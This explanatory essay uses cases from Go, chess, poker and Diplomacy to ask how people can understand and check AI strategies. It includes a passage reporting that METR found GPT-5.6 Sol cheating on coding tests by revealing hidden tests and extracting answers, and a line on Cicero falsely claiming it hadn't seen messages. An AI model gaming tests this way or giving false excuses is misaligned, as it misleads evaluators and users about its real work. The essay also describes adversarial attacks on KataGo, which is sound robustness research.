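# How people can understand and check AI strategies for hard decisions

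## Hard decisions, practical wisdom and why a machine might decide differently

A strategy, or policy, is a rule for what to do in each possible situation. People learn strategies from teachers and experience, and can usually explain them at least partly. Computer programs can now learn strategies too, often by practising against themselves, and they sometimes choose differently from an experienced person.

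A small example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an informal game between Fan Hui, the European champion, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. While choosing one of its moves, AlphaGo also predicted Fan Hui's best reply. He played elsewhere, but when he went over the game later, he preferred the predicted reply.

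That disagreement was easy to settle. An expert looked again and changed his mind, and the program beat him in all five games of their match, which gave outsiders a reason to think it was right. Now suppose the decision concerns a patient's treatment or a family quarrel over money, and a program recommends something no experienced doctor or relative would. How could anyone understand the strategy behind the recommendation, learn from it, or tell whether it is better than the human one? The answer depends a good deal on what makes the decision hard and on what experienced people contribute when calculation isn't enough.

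### Practical wisdom

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called that contribution phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. He defines it as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". He distinguishes it from science, which demonstrates things that could not be otherwise and that nobody therefore deliberates about. He also distinguishes it from craft, because a builder works for the sake of the finished house, whereas acting well is its own purpose. The practically wise person therefore has no proof or product for others to inspect, which is much of the reason practical wisdom is hard to check.

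Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars through experience, which takes time, and he thinks this is why there are young mathematicians but no young people with practical wisdom. He concludes that we should attend to the unproved opinions of experienced people no less than to proofs, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. A machine has not lived a human life, so anyone who wanted to trust its unexplained verdicts in the same way would need some other reason to do so.

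Aristotle also distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He praises it when the goal is noble but calls it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a correct grasp of which goals are worth pursuing. A program that wins at Go is clever in Aristotle's sense, pursuing a goal that its makers chose.

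### Seven ways to defeat calculation

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, bases its psychological account of wisdom on problems instead of the person. It treats wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimization cannot settle. The group includes computer scientists and psychologists, among them Igor Grossmann, who studies wise reasoning. The article draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. The preprint (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines seven kinds of intractability, all of which occur in ordinary life.

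| Kind | What defeats calculation | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values in conflict have no common scale | Taking a better-paid job far from ageing parents |
| Transformative | The outcome changes what the person wants | Having a first child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes, or give them probabilities that are not arbitrary | Choosing a trade at 18 for the next forty years |
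| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | Picking a dry day for an outdoor wedding six months ahead |
| Non-stationary | The underlying process keeps changing, so past frequencies mislead | Ordering a shop's stock from last year's sales while tastes shift |
| Out-of-distribution | The situation lies far outside one's experience or data | Driving on ice after years on dry roads |
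| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computation | Seating 100 wedding guests so that as many as possible sit near friends |

The journal version sorts these by what makes them hard. In incommensurable and transformative choices, the goal is unclear. In the next four rows, the goal may be clear, but nobody can attach sound probabilities to the outcomes. In the last row, a best answer exists, but nobody can find it. A decision can belong to several rows. In an example from BBC Science Focus' *The one surprising habit shared by the world's best decision-makers*, someone choosing a partner has to weigh humour against kindness and looks, and cannot know how either person will change.

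### Rules of thumb, and choosing between them

Johnson and colleagues describe two levels of strategy that people use when they cannot calculate an answer. Object-level strategies produce a candidate answer to the problem. Many are heuristics, rules of thumb that use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. Willa, one of the article's invented characters, has children who are fighting about money, and she may rely on a rule such as "prioritize family relationships". Ignoring information can help, because a complicated analysis of past cases tends to pick up coincidences along with real patterns (statisticians call this overfitting). A rule that uses only the most important information avoids the coincidences.

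Narratives are another object-level strategy. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has already lost and uses what he knows about voters and other campaigns to work out what might have caused the defeat. Johnson and his co-authors defended this idea in a 2022 reply to critics, concluding that people think in narratives rather than probabilities under radical uncertainty. Formal tools are also object-level strategies. Daphne, a cardiologist, consults a risk score as one input to her decision.

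But people have many such strategies, and some of them conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. People therefore need metacognition, the monitoring and steering of their own thinking. According to Johnson and colleagues, it has three functions. First, people use it to find the information a strategy needs, as when Ron checks whether he has the facts for his scenarios. Second, they use it to choose between conflicting strategies. Daphne, for example, could trust her own judgement or trust a knowledgeable colleague. Third, they use it to check whether the result makes sense. Willa would drop her usual advice to compromise if one child were exploiting the other.

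Daphne uses several metacognitive strategies in turn. She notices that she does not understand her patient's symptoms (intellectual humility), asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's expertise less useful (context adaptability), and finally adopts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). The article adds two more strategies, imagining several ways events could unfold and balancing different people's interests. Grossmann and Johnson (2025), in *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, argue that habits and shortcuts alone often fail on ill-defined problems and transformative decisions, which is where this second level of strategies is useful.

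The account agrees with Aristotle about particulars but is less strict about ends. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Johnson and colleagues observe that concern for others is central to most psychological models, and they suggest that serving the common good may often be the most effective course even for self-interested people, because they will meet the same people again and have reputations to keep. They also cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, and say that wise AI would perhaps share this orientation. This inference from people to AI is weak, because people depend on one another's goodwill throughout their lives and a program might not.

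### How a program learns a strategy

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. A network turns an input, such as a board position written as numbers, into an output through layers of simple calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. No programmer writes down the resulting strategy, and it is difficult to work out from the weights.

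In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Its policy gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, written *p*(*a*|*s*). Its value estimate, *v*(*s*), predicts how well things will turn out from situation *s* onward.

Go shows why a program needs both a policy and a value estimate. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250<sup>150</sup> possible sequences, a number with 360 digits. No computer can examine them all. A policy narrows the search to promising moves, and a value estimate shortens it by letting the program stop partway through a game and judge the position.

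Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human players' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly on positions held back for testing. They then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. The copy eventually won more than 80% of its games against the original network. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game. When they had used whole games instead, neighbouring positions were so alike that the network memorized results and did badly on new positions.

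During a match AlphaGo combines these networks in a tree search. The current position is the root of the tree and the possible continuations are its branches. The program runs down the tree again and again, each time choosing the move with the highest sum

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *u*(*s*,*a*), where *u*(*s*,*a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*,*a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

*Q* is the average evaluation from earlier runs through that move, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with *P* = 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4. After nine visits the bonus has fallen to a tenth of that, and the search tries other moves unless *Q* is high enough. At the end of each run, the program evaluates the position it has reached, partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly to the end. It then updates the averages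 along the path. After the last run, it plays the move it has visited most.

AlphaGo's decision therefore comes from the networks and the search together, so someone who understood only the networks would understand only part of the strategy. The strategy also draws on human play more than one might expect. The network that imitated people worked better for the probabilities *P* than the stronger network that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

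AlphaZero, the successor that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, dispenses with human games. It starts from random weights and knows only the rules. A single network outputs both the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*. The program plays itself, choosing moves by tree search, and scores each finished game *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Training then reduces the quantity

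*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>⊤</sup> log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second term shrinks as the network's probabilities **p** approach **π**, the probabilities the search produced. The last term keeps the weights *θ* small. In effect, the network learns to guess immediately what the search took time to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

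AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program full of hand-crafted knowledge, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialized processors generated the games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. The training method is general, but each strategy it produces is specific to one game. The team trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

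Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks that produce text. A model receives a prompt and outputs a token, which is a word or part of one. A program then adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Developers often refine these models with reinforcement learning, using rewards that may come from human ratings or automatic checks of the answer. A language model's policy covers anything people can put into words, so the model can advise on Willa's problem as readily as on a chess position.

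### Would machine wisdom resemble ours?

Johnson and colleagues set out a case for each answer and say plainly that they can only speculate.

A machine might make hard decisions very differently from people, partly because it has different limits on computation. Human metacognition largely serves to save limited mental resources, and many human biases may be side effects of this. A machine with far more computation might rationally put much more effort into a decision. People also leave much of their thinking to others, through the division of labour and through institutions that produce knowledge. AI systems have mostly not worked that way, and it is unclear whether one large, integrated store of knowledge is better or worse than dividing the work.

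*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains how human and machine thought differ by tracing the character of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, while the language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, about as many words as someone could speak in 5,000 years without pausing. A machine can also copy what it has learned directly to another machine, whereas people have to teach each other.

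The limit on computation matters most for anyone trying to follow a machine's strategy. People break a problem into subgoals because they cannot plan all the way to the end. A machine with enough computation doesn't need subgoals, and Griffiths thinks this is why Go experts have found some computer play alien (most famously the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol). The experts looked for the purpose of a move whose only merit was a small expected advantage many steps later. His other example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves, but those solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and are far easier to learn.

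AI strategies may converge with human ones partly because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, computation costs money for machines too. *Position: Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence* (2026) gives this as its main reason for building metacognition into AI: computing bills are growing, and systems need ways to decide where effort is worthwhile. Heuristics also help machines for the same reason they help people, which is that a sensible default does well when information is incomplete. And AI systems may eventually take part in human institutions and gain some of the same advantages from them that people do.

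AlphaZero offers some evidence on whether a machine would decide differently from people. It examined 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and concentrated on the promising lines, which Silver and colleagues call arguably a more "human-like" way to search. It also discovered the 12 most popular human openings on its own and played them frequently in training. But AlphaZero and human players were both trying to win under the same rules, and those rules partly determine which moves are good. We can therefore learn little from the openings about decisions in which the aim itself is in dispute.

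Both cases fit Griffiths' idea that similar constraints produce similar thinking, and they matter more for some of the seven kinds of problem than for others. Extra computation should make the most difference to problems that are hard because they require a lot of it. It doesn't put two values on a common scale, so any advantage a machine had on Willa's problem would have to come from something else. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether AI wisdom might exceed human wisdom, and how people would know if it did.

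### Which hard decisions come with a score

A program that learns from reward needs a score, and so does anyone who wants to test the program by its results. Problems with too many possibilities to search exhaustively often have a perfect measure of success. Nobody can compute the best move in Go, but the rules determine who has won, so a tester can compare two strategies by playing them against each other a hundred times.

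When probability is the obstacle, people can usually see a result, but it is a poorer guide. Strategies for chaotic processes are the easiest of these to check, because a weather service, for example, can compare thousands of old forecasts with what happened and learn how far ahead its forecasts are useful. In a non-stationary world, last year's score measures performance on a process that has since changed. A strategy's record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will do on an out-of-distribution one. Ron's election will have a clear result, but it will happen only once, and a win would not prove that his plan was sound.

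Nobody can score an incommensurable or transformative choice without first settling the question in dispute. A program could add up points for money and points for affection between siblings and maximize the total, but whoever decided how much each counted would have made Willa's decision for her. The choice to have a first child could be scored by the person before becoming a parent or by the same person afterward, and the two may disagree.

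*Metis AI* (2026) similarly separates tasks held up by missing information, where AI can help, from tasks held up by conflicting interpretations, where it cannot. The second claim looks too strong, since a program could at least lay out the competing interpretations for people to consider. But the distinction is about right as a guide to where results can train or test a strategy. A single decision often involves both kinds of problem. Daphne's hospital, for example, can count how many patients are alive after a year. But if her patient would give up some months of life to spend fewer of them in hospital, a program trained on survival has a score for length of life and none for avoiding time in hospital.

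## When a departure from human judgement is a discovery, an error or a different aim

Suppose Daphne, the cardiologist, would offer a patient an operation and a hospital program advises against it. She can't tell from the recommendation alone why they disagree. The program may have found a better way to achieve what she wants. It may have misjudged a patient unlike those in its training data. It may be good at raising a number, such as one-year survival, that only partly matches what the hospital cares about. It may forecast the same outcomes as Daphne but rank them differently. Or its plan may work only if someone recalculates the drug doses every hour, which the program can do but her ward can't.

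These five readings call for different responses, and each leads us to expect different evidence.

| Reading | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Better means | Program and expert want the same result, and the program's choice is likelier to bring it about | Better results in cases like this one, on a measure both accept; experts who study the choice change their minds |
| Mistake outside its competence | The situation is unlike those in training, and the program misjudges it | Bad results in this kind of case despite good results overall; estimates that collapse as events unfold |
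| Proxy success | The program achieves a measurable goal that differs from what people wanted | A high score that people reject once they see how the program got it |
| Different weighting of values | Program and expert expect the same outcomes but rank them differently | The disagreement survives after both accept the same forecast |
| Strategy for a bigger computer | The choice is right only for an agent that can calculate what has to follow | People who copy the choice do worse than with their usual methods; so does the program when it has less computation |

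A decision can be a discovery, an error, the result of a different aim, or more than one of these. The clearest examples come from games, where the rules at least determine who won.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game. On move 37 of the second, playing Black, it put a stone in a fairly open area on the fifth line from the right edge of the board.

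Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. A player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. The opponent usually replies along the edge and takes territory there, while the attacker becomes stronger in the middle. Players learn very young to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, because on the fifth the opponent seems to get too much territory in exchange.

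*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including two from people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have put AlphaGo's stone in the wrong place. One of the English-language commentators also took the move for a mistake. Lee Sedol left the room, then spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply after he came back. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where the colleague explaining the games to the staff stopped talking for a moment. The staff spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan, so even people who had helped to build the program couldn't explain the move.

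After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure Google Arts & Culture attributes to AlphaGo's own calculations. The search therefore had to depart far from human habit to choose it. If the match version still gave each move a search bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), and *P* was 0.0001 for move 37, a rival move with *P* = 0.4 would have had the larger bonus for roughly its first 4,000 visits. The search's evaluations of move 37 must then have been high enough to make up for its smaller bonus.

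Lee lost the game on move 211. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks move 37 decided it. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. That is the developer's opinion, and a single win can't show which of 211 moves was responsible. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), which analyses the game with a later program, KataGo, is better evidence. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This isn't fully independent confirmation, since KataGo learned in much the same way as DeepMind's programs. Expert opinion has also shifted. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, and that the move changed his mind. Silver reports that players now consider the idea reasonable.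 Together these make a good case that move 37 was a better way to reach a goal that everyone shared.

The 1-in-10,000 figure doesn't strengthen that case, because it measures only how unusual a move is, and an unusual move can be brilliant or terrible. Google gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, and that move won him the game.

### A poker bet that depends on exact calculation

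In 2017 the program Libratus beat some of the world's best players at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their money at any time. Noam Brown, who led the team that developed it, describes its most surprising bets in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. People usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or perhaps $150 if they feel adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000.

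Top players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with weak players who bet everything for no reason. Against Libratus, they found themselves spending five minutes deciding whether to risk the second-best possible hand. They lost heavily, even though every evening the team gave them a record of all the hands the program had held that day.

Brown adds that overbets work only in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. A simplified example shows why balance matters so much. Suppose the pot is $100, a player makes a final bet of *b* dollars, and the player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls (matches the bet) wins 100 + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* otherwise. If a fraction *f* of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

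*f*(100 + *b*) − (1 − *f*)*b* = *f*(100 + 2*b*) − *b*.

This is zero when *f* = *b*/(100 + 2*b*), and at that point the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. One in three $100 bets should be a bluff, compared with 49.75% of $10,000 bets. If the player bluffs ten percentage points too often, the opponent gains an average of $30 per call with the $100 bet and $2,010 with the $10,000 bet.

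So the professionals were partly right. The overbet is as bad as they thought for someone who can't keep the balance, and anyone who copied the size of Libratus's bets without the calculation behind them would have adopted the bad version. On this reading, the strategy suits only an agent with the machine's computing power. The evidence is incomplete, because Brown's account doesn't compare people who copied the bets with people who didn't. People can also become better able to use such a strategy. Brown says overbets have become much more popular in high-stakes games, where professionals now train with programs and can do some of the calculation before they sit down. The Rubik's cube is a clearer example of a strategy that suits only a computer, because a computer's shortest solution to one scramble doesn't help a person solve the next.

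### KataGo and the ring of stones

KataGo, the program that later endorsed move 37, is far stronger than any human player when it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

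The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that contained the adversary's scattered stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting. The win was valid under the rules, but it looks more like proxy success than good Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

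A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a real weakness in KataGo's play. The adversary first builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the capture.

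This adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million. A 10-million-visit search takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it can't be beating KataGo through general skill.

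People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a program. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. Other people have since repeated the attack against KataGo and used it on four more strong programs.

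KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | How often new adversaries won |
|---|---|
| Practice games that start from hand-written ring positions | 65% at 4,096 visits (network of December 2023); 56% at 65,536 visits (network of May 2024) |
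| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% at 65,536 visits; another attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defence made attacks harder, and a defender could learn to beat any particular attacker with little compute, but no defence taught the system to resist such attacks in general. Most of the attacks that worked were new versions of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues say that people would find the differences subtle and the new versions no harder to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer similarly says that two of the newer attacks, including the one on the vision transformer, still target ring-shaped groups. One adversary found a different weakness, a position in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two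 stones and cannot legally recapture.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its original type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learned a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test failed on large rings. But a vision transformer, a different type of network, failed in the same way, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may rarely meet the positions that would expose its mistake.

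Deeper search makes a system harder for people to exploit. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played with a single visit per move, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the attack needs more precision as the search grows and becomes difficult for people to learn. Researchers are also looking for ways to find such faults with fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an attacker before searching for situations in which a game-playing system fails.

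In these games, as with move 37, a very strong program evaluated a position in a way that people found strange. Its judgement of move 37 held up as the game went on and when a later program examined it, but the judgement of the ring failed the same way in game after game, and an amateur could predict when. The program's confidence would not have helped people tell the two cases apart.

### High scores from breaking the rules

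Reward hacking is the usual name for an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cupboards, which earns the reward but leaves the owner unable to find them.

The same thing can happen when people test a system. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does programming work (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR summarizes the results as a time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

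GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

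METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises above 270 hours. If METR throws those attempts out, it has no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It does believe, from other test results and the general trend, that the model is not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to take seriously as a measure of skill. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

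Someone who sees only the pass mark could easily mistake a copied answer for a discovery, because a clever new solution gets the same mark. To tell the two apart, testers have to look at how the model got its result and ask whether the method would be useful outside the test. A strange but legitimate program would still work for a customer whose problem has no hidden answer to copy. The boundary isn't always so clear, and METR suspects that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

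### Agreeing on the forecast and choosing differently

Diplomacy is a board game in which players move armies and fleets simultaneously, and success depends on alliances. In one version, Gunboat Diplomacy, the players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Meta's program Diplodocus plays this version, and Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes its style in *AI Finds A Way*.

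Germany's player normally relies on armies. Diplodocus built fleets instead and attacked Scandinavia, leaving Germany's western border open to France. Fleets can do little to defend Germany, so a French attack could be disastrous. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a Germany with fleets instead of armies, and Diplodocus got very good results. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, could improve their average results by copying the opening. He still won't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

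In an invented example, one strategy earns 40 points in every game, and another earns 100 points in half its games and nothing in the rest. The second has the better average, 50 against 40, so a program trained to maximize its average score will choose it. A player who cares about never scoring zero can choose the first without miscalculating. Dharna and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning favours a high expected reward, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome.

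Zijlstra's case is unusually good evidence of a difference in values because he accepts the program's forecast and still declines to follow its strategy. But it is one player's recollection, and he also says that experience teaches players not to commit themselves so early, so some of his caution may be habit. If he wanted only the highest total over a tournament, Diplodocus's strategy would serve that aim better than his safety margin.

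Values other than caution, such as honesty, can also be involved. Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy with conversation, was designed to keep its messages consistent with its plans. When an honest message would have put it at a disadvantage, it often sent none, and it sometimes told its ally afterwards that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Diplomacy players expect this from one another. A patient who got the same excuse from a hospital program would have good reason to object, even if the treatment went well.

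### Should people follow the better record?

When a program usually beats the experts, there is an obvious argument for doing what it recommends:

1. The program has a better record than the expert.
2. The record covers this case.
3. The program's aim is our aim.
4. So when they disagree, we should follow the program.

The argument is strong. Suppose that in 100 decisions the program and the expert are both right in 88, only the program is right in 7, only the expert is right in 2, and both are wrong in 3. The program's overall lead is small, at 95 to 90, but when exactly one of them is right, it is the program seven times out of nine. Someone who knew nothing else about a disagreement would do well to side with the program. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay from the time of Lee's match, asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators, and notes that chess programs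 have found many errors in commentaries on classic games.

GPT-5.6 Sol's test results undermine the first premise. Its record is 11 hours or over 270, depending on whether passing by breaking the rules counts as success, so nobody can compare it with an expert's record before settling that question. The results also count against the third premise, since a model that copies the answer is trying to pass the test rather than produce the working software its user wanted.

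KataGo is a counterexample to the second premise. It had an overwhelming record against people, but that record didn't cover ring-shaped groups. Such failures may matter less in medicine, because they need an opponent who steers the program into trouble and patients don't try to confuse their doctors, but lawyers and negotiators do have opponents. More generally, a long record may not reveal the gap. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. Daphne needs the program's record in disagreements about patients like hers, which the overall average can hide. She made a similar check before deferring to her junior colleague.

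The third premise fails in the case of Diplodocus for anyone who shares Zijlstra's dislike of disaster. The program may have the better record, and that record may cover exactly this opening, but it measures average scores.

Libratus shows that the conclusion can fail even if all three premises are true. It had beaten the professionals at the game they were playing, with the same aim of winning money. But a player who followed its advice for one enormous bet and then had to continue alone could still lose badly. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that we can carry out whatever the recommended choice commits us to.

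All of these conditions appear to have held for move 37, but a spectator in Seoul could hardly have known it. AlphaGo had then won all six of its formal games against professionals, five against Fan Hui and one against Lee. Before the fourth game against Lee, it had won all eight. The argument for following AlphaGo was therefore a little stronger when Lee played move 78 in that game, which AlphaGo went on to lose.

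## What it means to understand a strategy

A spectator in Seoul who understood AlphaGo's strategy could have judged move 37 without relying on AlphaGo's track record. But people use "understand" for at least four abilities: predicting what a strategy will do next, carrying it out oneself, explaining why it works, and knowing where it fails. A person can have any one of these without the other three.

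Someone can learn to predict an expert's decisions through long observation alone. A receptionist who has worked with Daphne, the cardiologist, for ten years may guess correctly which patients she will send for a heart scan. But he couldn't treat them himself, and he doesn't know why she wants the scans or which patients her habits serve badly.

Skilled performance doesn't guarantee the rest either. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions piloting and crane operation as skills that are easy to perform but difficult to describe. A crane operator may set down swinging loads gently every day and be unable to explain how. Two good operators may also use different techniques, so neither could predict the other's next movement, and they may not know what sort of gust would make their own technique fail.

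Someone can understand the reasons for a strategy without being able to predict or use it. Anyone who follows the arithmetic behind Libratus's enormous poker bets can explain why so many of them have to be bluffs, but still couldn't predict which hands Libratus will bluff with or keep the right balance of bluffs and strong hands at the table. Someone can also know where a strategy fails without being able to match it. Kellin Pelrine beat the Go program KataGo by surrounding its ring of stones, a situation he knew it handled badly, but he couldn't play nearly as well as KataGo in ordinary positions. Researchers have only a tentative explanation for why it misjudges the rings.

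Which kind of understanding matters depends on who is asking. Daphne's trainee wants to be able to do what the hospital's program does. Daphne has to decide tonight whether to overrule the program, so she mostly needs to know where it fails. A patient who contests the decision wants reasons for it.

### Perfect play that nobody can explain

A chess endgame tablebase provides a perfect strategy but doesn't give experts the reasons for its moves. It is a file covering every position with a small number of pieces, including the kings. For each position, it records who wins with perfect play and how far away the win is.

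A program builds the file backwards. It first lists all the positions in which Black is in checkmate. It then finds those where White can give checkmate immediately, then those where every Black move leads to one of these, and so on until it finds no more. If *D* counts single moves by either side, then *D* is 0 at checkmate, and in any other won position *s*

*D*(*s*) = 1 + min *D*(*s*′) when the winning side is to move,

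*D*(*s*) = 1 + max *D*(*s*′) when the losing side is to move,

where *s*′ is a position one move later (for the winning side, one that still wins). The winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest. Any position that the program never reaches, working back from the wins of both sides, is a draw.

Someone with the file open can therefore predict the next move and play it. The file's limits are also well known. It leaves out castling, and many tablebases ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The reader lacks only an explanation of the moves beyond the fact that they lead to the quickest win.

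Tablebases now cover all of the roughly 424 trillion chess positions with seven pieces. The longest known win among them, found in 2012, takes 549 moves. Experts who play through such wins learn very little from them. After looking at six-piece wins of more than 200 moves, the Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

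People have still learned some useful things from the tables. In 1851 two analysts, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz, proposed that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a defensive fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, studied the tables in detail and wrote three books on rook endings, minor-piece endings and endings without pawns. Analysts have also listed the mutual zugzwangs, positions in which having to move would hurt either player. A player who knows the important ones has positions to aim for or avoid without memorizing all the moves in between.

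A few findings are simple enough to use after hearing them once. When each side has a queen and a rook, the player to move wins in about 68% of positions, and the first player to give check usually wins. But checking first doesn't always work, and a player who does it still has to find the rest of a win that can last 117 moves.

The tables also don't show how difficult a position is for people, which human players need to know. A rook and bishop against a rook is generally a draw with perfect play, but according to one report, the grandmaster Keith Arkell has won it 27 times out of 27.

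### Does every good strategy have a short description?

Most strategies, good or bad, have no short description. Suppose a game has 100 possible situations and two choices in each, which makes 2<sup>100</sup> strategies. There are fewer than 2<sup>90</sup> descriptions shorter than 90 binary digits, so fewer than one strategy in a thousand can have a description that short. The rest need at least 90 digits, nearly as many as a plain list of all 100 choices.

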